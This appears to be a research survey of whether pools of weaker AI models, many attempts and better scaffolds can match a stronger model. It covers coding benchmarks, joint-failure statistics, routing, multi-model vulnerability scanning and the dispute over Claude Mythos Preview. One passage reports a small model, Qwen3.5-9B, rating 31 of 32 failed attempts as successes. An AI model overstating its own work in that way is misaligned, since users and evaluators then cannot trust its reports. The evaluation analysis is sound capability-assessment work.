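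The table compares Tmax-9B, the better of the two small models, with the earlier results. The "one chosen" figures for Tmax-9B are calculated from the share of the possible gain it recovered when it judged its own attempts.

| Tasks | Weaker model, one attempt | Many attempts, any success counts | Many attempts, one chosen without the grading tests | Stronger model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
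| SWE-bench Lite (Brown and colleagues) | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) | not tried | 43% |
| SWE-bench Verified (Sunkaraneni and colleagues) | 67.0% | 79.0% (8 attempts) | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| TBLite (Suvarna and colleagues) | 55.1% | 84.0% (32 attempts) | about 62% | 72.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (Suvarna and colleagues) | 31.5% | 61.8% (32 attempts) | about 45% | 62.3% |

A weak model that makes enough attempts still matches or beats a much stronger model's single attempt when the grading tests are used to check its answers. An evaluator who tried Tmax-9B once per task would badly underestimate what a user with a good checker could get from it. Without the tests, Tmax-9B falls well short. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B, the other small model, succeeded in only one of 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes.

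The stronger models in these comparisons were not the best available at the time. The best systems on the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 score 87.4%, compared with 61.8% for Tmax-9B with 32 attempts. Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger model in the SWE-bench Verified row, was released in November 2025, before GPT-5.4 nano.

That row also lacks the price advantage seen in 2024. In a version with fewer comparisons, eight attempts by GPT-5.4 nano plus selection cost $1.10 per issue and solved 76.2% of issues, while the reported cost for Claude Opus 4.5 was $1.05. Sunkaraneni and colleagues warn that the two costs come from different settings. Doubling the attempts to 16 raised coverage only from 79.0% to 79.2%. A better selector couldn't have helped much either, because most of the issues the system missed had no correct patch among the eight attempts.

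A second model might supply patches that the first one misses. In Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues' Java experiment, five models of about seven billion parameters together fixed 153 bugs, compared with 112 for the best of five larger models. The pool had 50 candidates per bug and the single model had ten, but even when only ten of the pool's candidates could be tested, the best selection rule found fixes for 137 bugs. The pool had no advantage on competition problems, where it solved 154 and the best larger model solved 155. Its total fell to 143 when only ten candidates per problem could be tested. The largest model in the study had only 16 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how a pool would compare with a frontier model.

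Someone who already has the best model gains less from adding another. *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) kept the number of attempts fixed and gave a third of them to a second model. Across four programming languages, the best pairs beat the best single model by 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points at five attempts.

### Giving the stronger model the same attempts

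GLM-5.2 also improved with repeated attempts. With 32 attempts, it solved 92% of TBLite, compared with 84% for Tmax-9B, so the gap narrowed from 17.7 points to 8. More of the gap remained on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Comparing the models at equal numbers of attempts favors GLM-5.2 in one respect, because each of its attempts takes more computation. It uses about 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters for each word, so if attempts are equally long, 32 by Tmax-9B take about as much arithmetic as seven by GLM-5.2. Fitting the kind of curve Brown and colleagues used to GLM-5.2's two scores gives roughly 86% at seven attempts, which is close to Tmax-9B's score at 32. A user with one ordinary computer might still prefer Tmax-9B, because GLM-5.2 would not run on it.

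The scaffold can matter as much as the number of attempts. Suvarna and colleagues ran their main comparison in a scaffold designed for small models. In another scaffold, GLM-5.2 averaged 84.2% per attempt over three runs, a score that Tmax-9B needed 32 attempts to reach.

Frontier models also benefit substantially from repeated sampling. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of visual software engineering, GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game tasks on the first attempt and 18 within three. It solved ten of the 29 on every attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so for only one.

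These comparisons all count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. When Suvarna and colleagues had each model choose from its own 32 attempts on TBLite, Tmax-9B achieved 23% of its possible gain over a single attempt, and GLM-5.2 achieved 74%. That works out to about 62% of tasks solved for Tmax-9B and 87% for GLM-5.2, a wider gap than when each model had a single attempt. If GLM-5.2 had chosen from Tmax-9B's attempts, Tmax-9B would have reached about 76%, but the user would have needed access to the stronger model.

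## A study of how often 67 models fail on the same question

Adding a model to a pool can only help on tasks that the other models fail. In June 2026 Josef Chen published a study that tried to measure how often current models all fail the same question. A correction in September overturned its main numbers but not the mathematics behind them.

The main pool had 67 chat models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open-weight models that cost three cents per million tokens (fragments of words) of output. Chen used a second pool of 15 models for voting experiments. Each model answered each question once, at the setting that makes its output least random. A program compared the models' final answers to 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500 with reference answers. Chen also used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and GPQA-Diamond,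 a set of graduate-level science questions. Eighteen models wrote programs for 63 hard programming problems, and these programs had to pass hidden tests.

The quantity of interest is the joint failure rate β, the share of questions on which every model in the pool is wrong. Since a vote, a router or a cascade can only return an answer that some member gave, its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. A perfect chooser, which returns a right answer whenever any member gave one, reaches exactly 1 − β. If the best single model is wrong on a share w of the questions, the most that any such rule can add to its score is

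w − β.

In Chen's June results on the programming problems, the best model scored 82.5% and a perfect chooser would have scored 92.1%. Here w is 17.5% and β is 7.9%, so combining the models could have added at most 9.6 percentage points.

### Why pairs of models don't reveal joint failure

Researchers usually describe the overlap between models by the correlation between the errors of two models, averaged over all pairs. Chen showed that this number cannot determine β. An invented example with two pools, each with models A, B and C answering four yes-or-no questions, shows why:

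| Question | Models that are wrong in the first pool | Models that are wrong in the second pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | B and C | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | A and B | C |

In both pools every model gets half the questions right, and every pair of models fails together on exactly one question in four. All the pairwise correlations are therefore zero. But the joint failure rate is 0% in the first pool and 25% in the second.

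The example also shows that the ceiling can be a poor guide to how a particular rule scores. A majority vote in the first pool is right only on question 1, so it scores 25%, although the ceiling is 100%. In the second pool it scores 75%, which is the ceiling.

Chen's June data seemed to contain a large, real case of joint failure. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of the 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. Every model also failed the same five of the 63 programming problems (7.9%) and the same ten of 79 science questions (12.7%) from which Chen had removed the answer options. With the options left in, at least one model answered each science question correctly, but that is weak evidence of skill, because if 52 models guessed among four options, at least one would almost certainly be right.

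### The shared failures were mostly faulty questions

Chen's web page about the study, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), now reports an audit that traced all 17 mathematics failures to the evaluation. Sixteen were grading errors, and one was an answer that had been cut off. Some reference answers were written in a form such as "x=5" or "864 inches²", which the grading program could not match to any response. After the correction, at least one model solved each of the 330 problems.

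The best model's score rose from 83.6% to 98.8%, and the most that a perfect chooser could add fell from 11.2 points to 1.2. Most of the apparent benefit of combining models disappeared along with the joint failures. This is probably because a grader that rejects some ways of writing a right answer marks different models wrong on different problems, depending on how each wrote its answer. A perfect chooser can then raise the score by picking a model whose notation the grader accepts.

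The other results changed in the same direction. Some programming problems have several correct outputs, and once the checkers allowed for this, each problem was solved by at least one model. Most of the ten science questions made no sense without their answer options. Chen selected 54 questions that made sense without options and had five AI models judge the answers. By majority verdict, at least one model answered each question correctly, but four questions had no answer that all five judges accepted as correct. The only remaining joint failure is on one of 124 MMLU-Pro questions, and raters considered that question ambiguous.

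These tests are too small to show that joint failure never happens. No joint failures in 330 questions is compatible with a true rate of about 1%, and none in 54 with a rate of about 6%.

The argument about pairwise correlations still holds. The mistake was to treat an excess of joint failures as evidence of a blind spot shared by all the models. Every model will fail a question whose reference answer is unusable, just as every model will fail a question that is too hard for all of them. No statistic calculated from the scores can distinguish the two cases, so someone has to read the questions.

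Other researchers who read questions that multiple models had failed found similar problems. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) examined 16 questions about Mexican regulations that both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-27B had failed. For 13 of them, the documents given to the models didn't contain the answer. One had an outdated answer key, and two were badly constructed. In *FinExam-10K* (2026), all 17 models failed 188 questions from finance exams, and 141 of those lacked necessary context. The other 47 may be real joint failures. On 41 of the 188, all 17 models chose the same wrong option, which could reflect a common misconception or a wrong answer key.

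In a safety evaluation, this kind of faulty grading is dangerous because it makes a whole pool of models look unable to do things that some or all of them can do. The agreement between the models also makes the result look reliable.

### Choosing an answer without a checker

With a ceiling near 100%, the difficulty is knowing which model to believe. Majority voting does this badly when the models differ in quality. Chen tested all 455 possible groups of three from the pool of 15 models and found that the vote scored, on average, 10 points below the group's best member on the hard questions and 2 points below on the easy ones, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, found a similar result with other pools. Votes by three models beat their strongest member in 9.95% of groups on MMLU-Pro and 4.68% on TruthfulQA, a test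 of common misconceptions. Kim also found that a popular measure of a group's diversity was almost perfectly correlated with its average error rate, so choosing the most "diverse" models can mean choosing the worst ones.

Voting works better when the models are similarly accurate. When Chen limited the comparison to six such models, voting among three different models beat voting over three attempts by the best of them by an average of 2.7 points. Selecting models whose errors differ may help a little more. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), five-model ensembles selected this way gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 15.4 for matched ensembles that answered the same number of questions.

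Chen's trained router used only a question's wording and subject. It captured about 9% of the possible gain, with enough uncertainty that the true figure could be zero. Larger pools don't solve the problem. In *OrchSLM* (2026), which combined small models, coverage kept rising as the pool grew, but the accuracy of the selected answers usually peaked at three or four models. Each new model added some right answers that the others lacked, but also wrong answers that it gave just as consistently.

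According to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), a router's failure shows only the limits of that type of router with the information it had, so a good router may still be possible. Chen's cascade had better information. GPT-5-nano answered each question five times, and when its answers differed, the question went to Claude Opus 4.8. For the same budget, this scored 11.4 points higher than sending questions to Opus at random. The advantage shrank almost to zero as Chen added noise to the signal from these differences. But the cascade saved money by using the strong model selectively, so it doesn't help someone who has only weak models.

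### Luck that looks like specialization

Part of the gain that routers fail to capture may not exist. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of each other. If an evaluator records one answer from each, at least one will be right on about 75% of the questions, so always choosing the right model appears to gain 25 percentage points over using either model alone. But a router that had to choose before seeing the answers would gain nothing, because neither model is better than the other on any question.

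To test this, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, 2026) trained five copies of a seven-billion-parameter model on the same geometry problems, changing only the random seed. Each copy then answered 240 new problems, 16 times each. They counted a copy as able to solve a problem if it succeeded at least twice. Choosing the best copy for each problem appeared to beat the best single copy by 11.3 points.

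The test pools the 80 results for each problem and reassigns them at random to the five copies. This leaves the difficulty of each problem unchanged but removes any real difference between the copies. The average gap after shuffling was still 9.6 points, so chance alone could account for most of the 11.3-point gap. When Cakiroglu and colleagues used half the answers to choose the best copy and the other half to score it, the gap was only 2 points.

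They also calculated how good a router must be to be worth using. Let L be the gap between the perfect chooser and the best single model, D the share of problems that some members can solve and others can't, and e the share of those problems for which the router picks a member that can't. Then

router's gain = L − D·e.

With L = 11.3% and D = 23.3%, the router must pick wrongly on fewer than about 48% of the problems where the choice matters. Two of the three routers that used the problem's text did not meet this threshold. The third picked wrongly on 41% and gained 1.7 points, which was within the margin of error.

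The test can miss real differences. It detected a true gap of about 5 points in only half of simulations. It did detect specialization after longer training on two different sets of problems, with a gap of 5.4 points compared with 3.2 after shuffling. Even then, no router gained anything at the low standard of two successes in 16. At a standard of at least 70% success, sending each problem to the copy trained on that kind gained about 2 points, again with a margin of error that reached zero.

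Copies of one model are an extreme case, and models from different developers seem to differ in more lasting ways. In *The Capability Frontier* (2026), Fowler, Smith and colleagues ran 21 models from nine developers ten times on each of 16 benchmarks. The best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%. A perfect chooser scored 89.4% before a correction for luck and 88.8% after it. Luck mattered more on some benchmarks, such as the programming test BigCodeBench, where the correction lowered the perfect chooser's score from 53.6% to 49.1%. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) likewise found a gap for a pool of nine models, with a perfect chooser scoring 82.7% and the best router 68.4%. Much of that gap remained when each model answered every question ten times.

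The shuffling test is therefore most useful for pools of closely related models, such as several versions trained from the same open-weight model. In a mixed pool, the more common problem is that the differences between models are real but hard to predict from the question.

### What changes when the user can check

The poor results of voting and routing have little bearing on a user who can check the outputs, since that user can run every model and keep whatever works. In the example of the two models with a 50% chance each, such a user would have a 75% chance of success, but two attempts by one of the models would give the same chance.

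Fowler and colleagues calculated how far this could go with a checker that is free and never wrong:

| Benchmark | Best model, one attempt | Perfect choice of model in advance | One attempt by each of 21 models, checked | Ten attempts by each, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 40.8% | 49.0% | 57.4% | 74.2% |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 35.8% | 49.1% | 66.7% | 77.5% |
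| LeetCode (programming) | 79.1% | 87.7% | 89.3% | 93.9% |
| Average of all 16 benchmarks | 82.4% | 88.8% | 91.7% | 95.2% |

The largest gains are on the benchmarks where the best model still fails often, and these benchmarks also most resemble the tasks in a capability threshold. These gains are expensive. On Terminal-Bench, one attempt at a task by the best model cost $2.61, while ten attempts by every model cost about $123.

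The pool includes the strongest model and gets up to 210 attempts per task, so these figures don't show that weak models can replace a strong one. Some of the gain must come from repetition. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Teng-Ruei Chen (2026) compared repetition with variety directly by running each of three models 30 times on each of the 500 MATH-500 problems. Three attempts by Nemotron Nano, a nine-billion-parameter reasoning model from NVIDIA, solved 97.99% of the problems at least once, the same share as one attempt by each of the three models.

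Variety may matter more among weaker models. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) found that for 11 small open models on the same problems, trying all of them and keeping any right answer beat a perfect choice of model in advance by 3.5 points. For the three newer models, the difference was 0.6 points. But the two experiments used different settings, and neither separated the effect of variety from the benefit of extra attempts.

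In Teng-Ruei Chen's data, the weaker Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct solved 76.2% of the problems in an average attempt and 91.0% in at least one of 30 attempts. The stronger Nemotron Nano, a newer model with about an eighth as many parameters, solved 96.1% in an average attempt. So on these problems, the older, larger model would still solve fewer with 30 attempts and a perfect checker than the newer one did in an average attempt.

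Josef Chen's pool would allow a broader test. After the correction, the best of the 67 models missed four of the 330 mathematics problems, and the other 66 solved all four between them. Those 66 would therefore solve more problems together than the best model if there were fewer than four that only the best model solved. Chen has released the results for each question, so anyone can count those problems. There are probably few, because the 66 still include several models close to the frontier. A test relevant to thresholds would remove all of those models and use harder questions, since the best model's score of 98.8% on these leaves almost no room for a difference.

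Josef Chen counted only one answer per model, so the measured joint failure rate also does not limit a pool whose models can try again. If every model gets a question wrong on its first try, at least one may still get it right within a hundred tries.

The ceiling also stops applying when models build on each other's work. Suppose a task has two steps, and one model can do only the first while another can do only the second. Each fails the whole task every time, so the joint failure rate is 100% and no vote or router can succeed. But if the first model passes its result to the second, they succeed every time. An evaluator couldn't discover this by comparing the models' separate scores, and would have to run them together.

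## Searching software for flaws with several models at once

A search for security flaws is open-ended. Nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains, and every real one a model finds counts. Two models that look in different places can therefore both succeed, so the task should suit a pool of models.

### Two scans of real code

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, October 2026) reports the broadest test. In it, 24 configurations, each a model with a particular scaffold, searched one production program for flaws twice. The program passes requests to AI models, and about 150 of its files looked worth checking. Its flaws weren't public at the time, so the models could not have memorized reports of them.

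Each model examined the suspicious files and wrote reports. In a separate session, it reviewed its own reports and dropped those it judged wrong. Galea Curmi and Wilde merged reports of the same underlying flaw. A model from a different family reviewed each new finding, and a finding counted only if a test program could reproduce the flaw on a local copy of the software.

The 48 runs found 265 flaws. The best configuration, which used the open-weight model GLM-5.3, found 160 of them (60.4%) in its two runs. Of the 265 flaws, 38 were each found by only one model. Even if that model was GLM-5.3 in all 38 cases, the other 23 configurations together must have found at least the remaining 227, which is 42% more than the best configuration found alone.

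But the pool had 46 runs and GLM-5.3 had two. Going by the published costs per flaw, the pool's runs cost about $2,400 and GLM-5.3's about $210, so the pool's budget would have paid for about 23 runs of GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 found 127 flaws in its first run and 115 in its second, with 82 in both, so the first run caught 71% of the flaws found in the second. If it also caught 71% of all the flaws GLM-5.3 can find, the 23 runs would have found at most roughly 178. The true maximum is probably higher, since both runs tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. Two runs are too few to tell whether it is as high as 227.

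A small pool of cheap models would be a more useful comparison. OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.3-Flash and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 each found about 130 flaws in two runs. Together they cost about $104, half as much as GLM-5.3. The study doesn't report how many different flaws the three found between them, but they would have found more than GLM-5.3 if two of them found 31 flaws that the third missed. GPT-5.6 Luna found the most flaws rated high or critical, about 60 of the 91 in an average run, although the program's maintainers usually consider such ratings too high.

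The agent software differed along with the models. OpenAI's models ran in OpenAI's own coding agent, Anthropic's ran in Anthropic's, and most of the open-weight models ran in a minimal one. In a second experiment, Galea Curmi and Wilde kept each model's agent software fixed and changed the instructions. With a minimal prompt, GLM-5.1 averaged 30.5 flaws per run and GPT-5.5 averaged 80. A detailed prompt, which listed types of flaws and gave advice on avoiding false reports, raised the averages to 71.5 and 86.5. An evaluator who used only the minimal prompt would therefore have underestimated GLM-5.1, which found less than half as many flaws as GPT-5.5 with that prompt but more than four-fifths as many with the detailed one. The detailed prompt also raised the share of GLM-5.1's reports that were false or unresolved, from 13% to 28%.

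Echo, a company that sells code scanning with several models, found much less overlap in November 2026. Its press release, *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (IT Business Net, 2026), describes how Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 searched three widely used open-source projects. The models made 446 reports. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) explains that Echo removed repeats, documented behavior, false alarms and problems that an attacker could not reach. That left 121 distinct potential issues. All three models found one of them, two models found each of another 20, and only one model found each of the remaining 100.

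By these counts, any two of the models shared roughly 9% of the issues that either found. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, two runs of the same model shared between 35% and 83%. This suggests that the models in Echo's scan probably do differ, but the two studies also used different codebases and methods of merging reports. According to *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026), Echo ran each model only once per project, so nobody knows how much a second run of Mythos would have agreed with the first. Smith describes a flaw, found only by Mythos, that could crash a server. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it while looking for another kind of attack. Either model might have searched differently on another run.

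Many of the 121 issues may also be harmless. Echo tried to exploit only the 55 that the models had rated high or critical. Thirteen of the exploits didn't work, 11 did less damage than the model had predicted, and the other 31 issues kept a high rating. GLM-5.3 wrote the test programs for all three models' findings, so its weaknesses could have affected which ones passed.

GLM-5.3's search cost about $22, GPT-5.6 Sol's $30 and Mythos's $303. Mythos had the most validated findings, but Echo's announcement doesn't give each model's total, so we can't tell whether the two cheaper models together matched Mythos at about a sixth of the price.

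### Why fixed challenges show smaller gains

Pools have added less on tests with a fixed list of challenges. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) used 33 challenges from Cybench, a set of hacking-competition exercises. They varied only the scaffold, running every agent on alias2-mini, a mid-level model from Alias Robotics, where most of them work. The two best scaffolds solved 15 challenges each, and four scaffolds together solved 17. In earlier tests by the company, under somewhat different limits, alias2-mini solved 16 when it had three attempts at each challenge. Much of the small gain from combining four scaffolds may therefore come from making four attempts at each challenge.

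The four scaffolds solved 19 challenges when they could exchange notes through a shared file, compared with 17 when they ran side by side without one. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the increase to the exchange. But of the five newly solved challenges they list, three were solved by a scaffold that neither read the file nor wrote to it. Each setup ran only once, so chance could explain the difference. The tables are also inconsistent, and one in the appendix shows the four scaffolds solving 29 challenges together.

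Part of the contrast with open-ended search comes from how the totals are calculated. The Cybench total includes the 16 challenges that none of the four scaffolds solved. In the search for unknown flaws, the total includes only flaws the pool found, so the joint failure rate is zero by definition. GLM-5.3's 60.4% is its share of those flaws. Its share of all the flaws in the program is certainly no higher and may be much lower.

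Measured the same way, the best scaffolds on Cybench solved 15 of the 17 challenges that at least one scaffold solved, or 88%, so a difference remains. Each Cybench challenge has one goal, and the scaffolds mostly succeeded or failed together. All four solved four challenges and none solved 16, so the choice of scaffold mattered for 13, and the best scaffolds solved 11 of those. In an open search, a model also has to choose where to look and when to stop, so two equally able models can return different flaws even if each could have found the other's when pointed at the right file.

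*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) removes most of that choice by giving models the file that contains the flaw. It tested ten small or inexpensive models on 95 known flaws in eight open-source projects. To get credit, a model had to identify the right flaw, its cause and its effect. Simecek and colleagues work at AISLE, a security company whose own system originally found all 95 flaws.

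The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 flaws in four passes. One pass by each of the four best models found 68 on average, three more than Luna alone. Twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, about half the $128 cost of Luna's four passes. All ten models together, with four passes each, found 84.

| Test | Best member | Whole pool | Best member's share of the pool's finds |
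|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaws in one program (Galea Curmi and Wilde) | 160 (2 runs) | 265 (48 runs) | 60% |
| 95 known flaws, files supplied (Simecek and colleagues) | 65 (4 passes) | 84 (40 passes) | 77% |
| 33 Cybench challenges (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues) | 15 (1 run) | 17 (4 runs) | 88% |

The pools also differ greatly in size, which explains some of the pattern. *HoF-Bench* still shows that a pool can gain a good deal on a fixed list if the items are varied enough. There were 21 flaws that every model found, mostly in web applications, and 11 that no model found, nine of them in programs written in C. No frontier model searched for these flaws, so the test can't show whether the pool would match one. That question became a public dispute after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

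### Two models in one attempt

Except in the shared-file experiment, all of these pools combine the results of separate searches. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, instead had two models take turns within one attempt, a method it calls an alloy. Its agent has up to 80 moves, such as running a command, to demonstrate a flaw in a website. XBOW's *Agents Built From Alloys* explains that the software randomly chooses which model makes each move. Both models work from one conversation, in which each sees the other's moves as its own. XBOW reports that the approach raised its success rate on fixed benchmarks from 25% to 40% and then to 55%.

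XBOW also compared pairs of agents, apparently counting a challenge as solved if either agent solved it:

| Pair of agents | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.2% |
| Two alloys of Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% |

Running Gemini and Sonnet in separate attempts was no better than running Sonnet twice, but mixing them within each attempt added 11 points with the same number of agents. XBOW's explanation is that a challenge may need five good ideas, three of which come easily to Sonnet and two to Gemini. If so, the mixed models did better by building on each other's work.

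The gain depended on the models being different. Alloys of two Anthropic models scored about the average of their members, and a model far behind its partner could lower the result.

A newer model soon overtook the alloy. On August 15, 2025, de Moor and Ziegler reported in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that GPT-5 alone scored 79% on XBOW's internal benchmarks, compared with 55% for the alloy of Sonnet and Gemini. If the benchmarks were the same, both alloys in the table also scored below GPT-5. On live websites, a single run with GPT-5 found 70% of the flaws that the alloy had found, while a single run with the alloy found 23% of those GPT-5 had found. GPT-5 also needed fewer moves, with a median of 17 per working attack instead of 24. Combining two models of one generation improved on both but didn't match the next model. De Moor and Ziegler don't report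 results for an alloy that includes GPT-5, so it's unclear whether a weaker partner could have improved its performance.

OpenAI had judged GPT-5 to be below its High threshold for cybersecurity and about as capable as its older model o3 in hacking exercises. De Moor and Ziegler attribute the difference between that assessment and XBOW's result to XBOW's scaffold, which gives the model specialized tools and divides the work among several agents. XBOW has a commercial reason to credit its scaffold, and the threshold covers more than finding flaws in websites. The result still suggests that testing a model with a poor scaffold can hide as much ability as testing it without a second model.

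### What false alarms cost

Every model added to a pool also adds false alarms. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, of which 10 contain a flaw. Three models each flag 60% of the flawed functions and 10% of the 990 sound ones, independently of each other. One model alone finds 6 flaws and raises 99 false alarms. All three miss a given flaw only 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time, so together they find about 9.4 flaws. But all three leave a given sound function unflagged only 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time, so together they raise about 268 false alarms. The pool therefore raises about 50 extra false alarms for each extra flaw it finds.

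Checking only the functions that at least two models flag would give 6.5 flaws and 28 false alarms, which is more flaws and fewer false alarms than a single model gives. However, this depends on the models making different mistakes, and they often make the same ones. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from the security company Snyk, all 25 runs on one small project reported a type of database flaw. Snyk uses this to show how models can mistake dangerous-looking code for an exploitable flaw. In Echo's scan, all three models initially agreed on eight issues, and filtering removed seven of them.

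Models also tend to find the same real problems, so 9.4 flaws is optimistic. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 150 known errors. One review found 56 errors, and a review by a different model found 64. Together they found 85, but would have found about 96 if their results had been independent.

The assumed rate of false alarms, however, is far too high for current systems. Companies usually publish the share of reports that are false, not the share of sound functions that a model flags. In the example, flagging 10% of sound functions makes 94% of one model's reports false. The security company Palo Alto Networks saw about 30% with frontier models, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Galea Curmi and Wilde measured between 5.5% and 34.5% after the models had reviewed their own reports. If 30% of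 the reports are false, a model that finds 6 flaws raises 2.6 false alarms, so it flags about 0.26% of the sound functions.

Whether the pool is worthwhile then depends on how one weighs missed flaws against wasted work. Vercel's *DeepsecBench*, a test from the company behind the scanner that Galea Curmi and Wilde used, combines the two in one score:

score = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R).

Here P is the share of reports that are correct and R is the share of flaws found. The formula gives R twice the weight of P, on the grounds that a missed flaw stays in the program while a false alarm doesn't make it less secure. Applied to the invented program, it gives these results:

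| Sound functions flagged by each model | One model | Score | Any of three models | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 flaws, 99 false alarms | 21 | 9.4 flaws, 268 false alarms | 15 |
| 1% | 6 flaws, 10 false alarms | 54 | 9.4 flaws, 29 false alarms | 59 |
| 0.26% | 6 flaws, 2.6 false alarms | 62 | 9.4 flaws, 7.7 false alarms | 82 |

The pool is worse than one of its members at the highest rate but much better at a rate typical of current systems, although 45% of its reports would then be false, compared with 30% for one model. Filtering therefore largely determines whether a pool is useful, but it can also discard correct reports. When Galea Curmi and Wilde checked the reports that models had rejected during self-review, more than half were correct. Many duplicated reports the model had kept, but self-review still lost about 10% of the real defects in an average run. Their published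 costs exclude the independent review and the test programs, which a user of the pool would have to pay for.

A defender has to find as many flaws as possible and deal with every false alarm, so the size of the models' combined list matters a great deal. An attacker can stop at the first flaw that works, so if one model already finds several serious flaws in a program, a second model adds little, however different its list is. A second model could matter more on a program where the first finds almost nothing. Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, may be one. According to Axios, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said Mythos had found one low-severity bug there, along with several false alarms.

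## The dispute over whether small models match Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but released it only to selected organizations, because the model was so good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic highlighted flaws the model had found, including a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, two operating systems common on servers and network equipment. AISLE, the security company whose researchers later built *HoF-Bench*, replied that small open-weight models could reproduce much of the same analysis. If AISLE is right, restricting one strong model withholds less capability than it seems to.

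Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute. Anthropic sells access to its models, while AISLE, which argues that the system matters more than the model, sells a system that uses models from several developers to find and repair flaws. The Canadian AI company Cohere has since bought AISLE, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues*.

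### What AISLE tested

Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, described three tests in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. For the FreeBSD test, AISLE gave eight models only the function that contained the flaw, told them it handled data arriving over the network, and asked them to assess it. All eight found the flaw in a single call, without tools. The smallest, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each word and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

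The OpenBSD flaw is subtler. Only GPT-OSS-120b, a larger model from the same family, recovered the full chain of reasoning behind it, and the open-weight Kimi K2 recovered part of it. Qwen3 32B had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but called the OpenBSD code robust. The third test was a short Java program that looks vulnerable but isn't. GPT-OSS-20b passed it, while GPT-OSS-120b and many larger commercial models failed. Fort calls the frontier "jagged" because the rankings changed so much from task to task.

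According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a penetration tester, AISLE's OpenBSD prompt told the models to consider how certain numbers in the code wrap around when they grow too large, which is central to the flaw. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning software, left that hint out of the tests in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the same function eight times each. Only four of the 40 answers contained all three parts of the explanation, and one of those four went on to call the code safe. The part the models missed most often was the wraparound, which AISLE's prompt had named.

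### Spotting a flaw in a whole file

Someone looking for an unknown flaw doesn't know which function contains it, so Semgrep also gave its five models the entire file and asked them to find the vulnerability. On the OpenBSD file, only one of 40 runs named the right function as its main finding, and it explained only part of the flaw. The five included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were among the strongest generally available models, so the difficulty wasn't limited to small models.

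David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested three models on six flaws linked to Mythos. The models got the right file, tools for reading the code, and three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 found the assigned flaw in five of its 18 attempts, which covered two of the six flaws, and it came across a third while looking for another. A Claude model found one flaw once. The paper calls this model Opus 4.7 but lists the identifier of Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. Kimi K2 submitted 21 candidates and found none of the six. Adding the other two models to GPT-5.5 would not have found any more of the flaws.

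AISLE's second study, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*, gave models the whole FreeBSD file but more help reading it. A simple scanner first has a model write a briefing on the file, including where outside data enters. The model then searches for flaws using prompts written around common memory errors. Over several more rounds, it reviews each finding skeptically and can search the rest of the code. The scanner never runs the program.

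Together, the three studies show how much the FreeBSD result depends on help:

| Model | Function supplied | Whole file, simple prompt or tools | Whole file, AISLE's scanner | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 3 | Semgrep; AISLE for the scanner |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | – | Semgrep |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 | – | Semgrep |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | AISLE; David and Gervais for the file |
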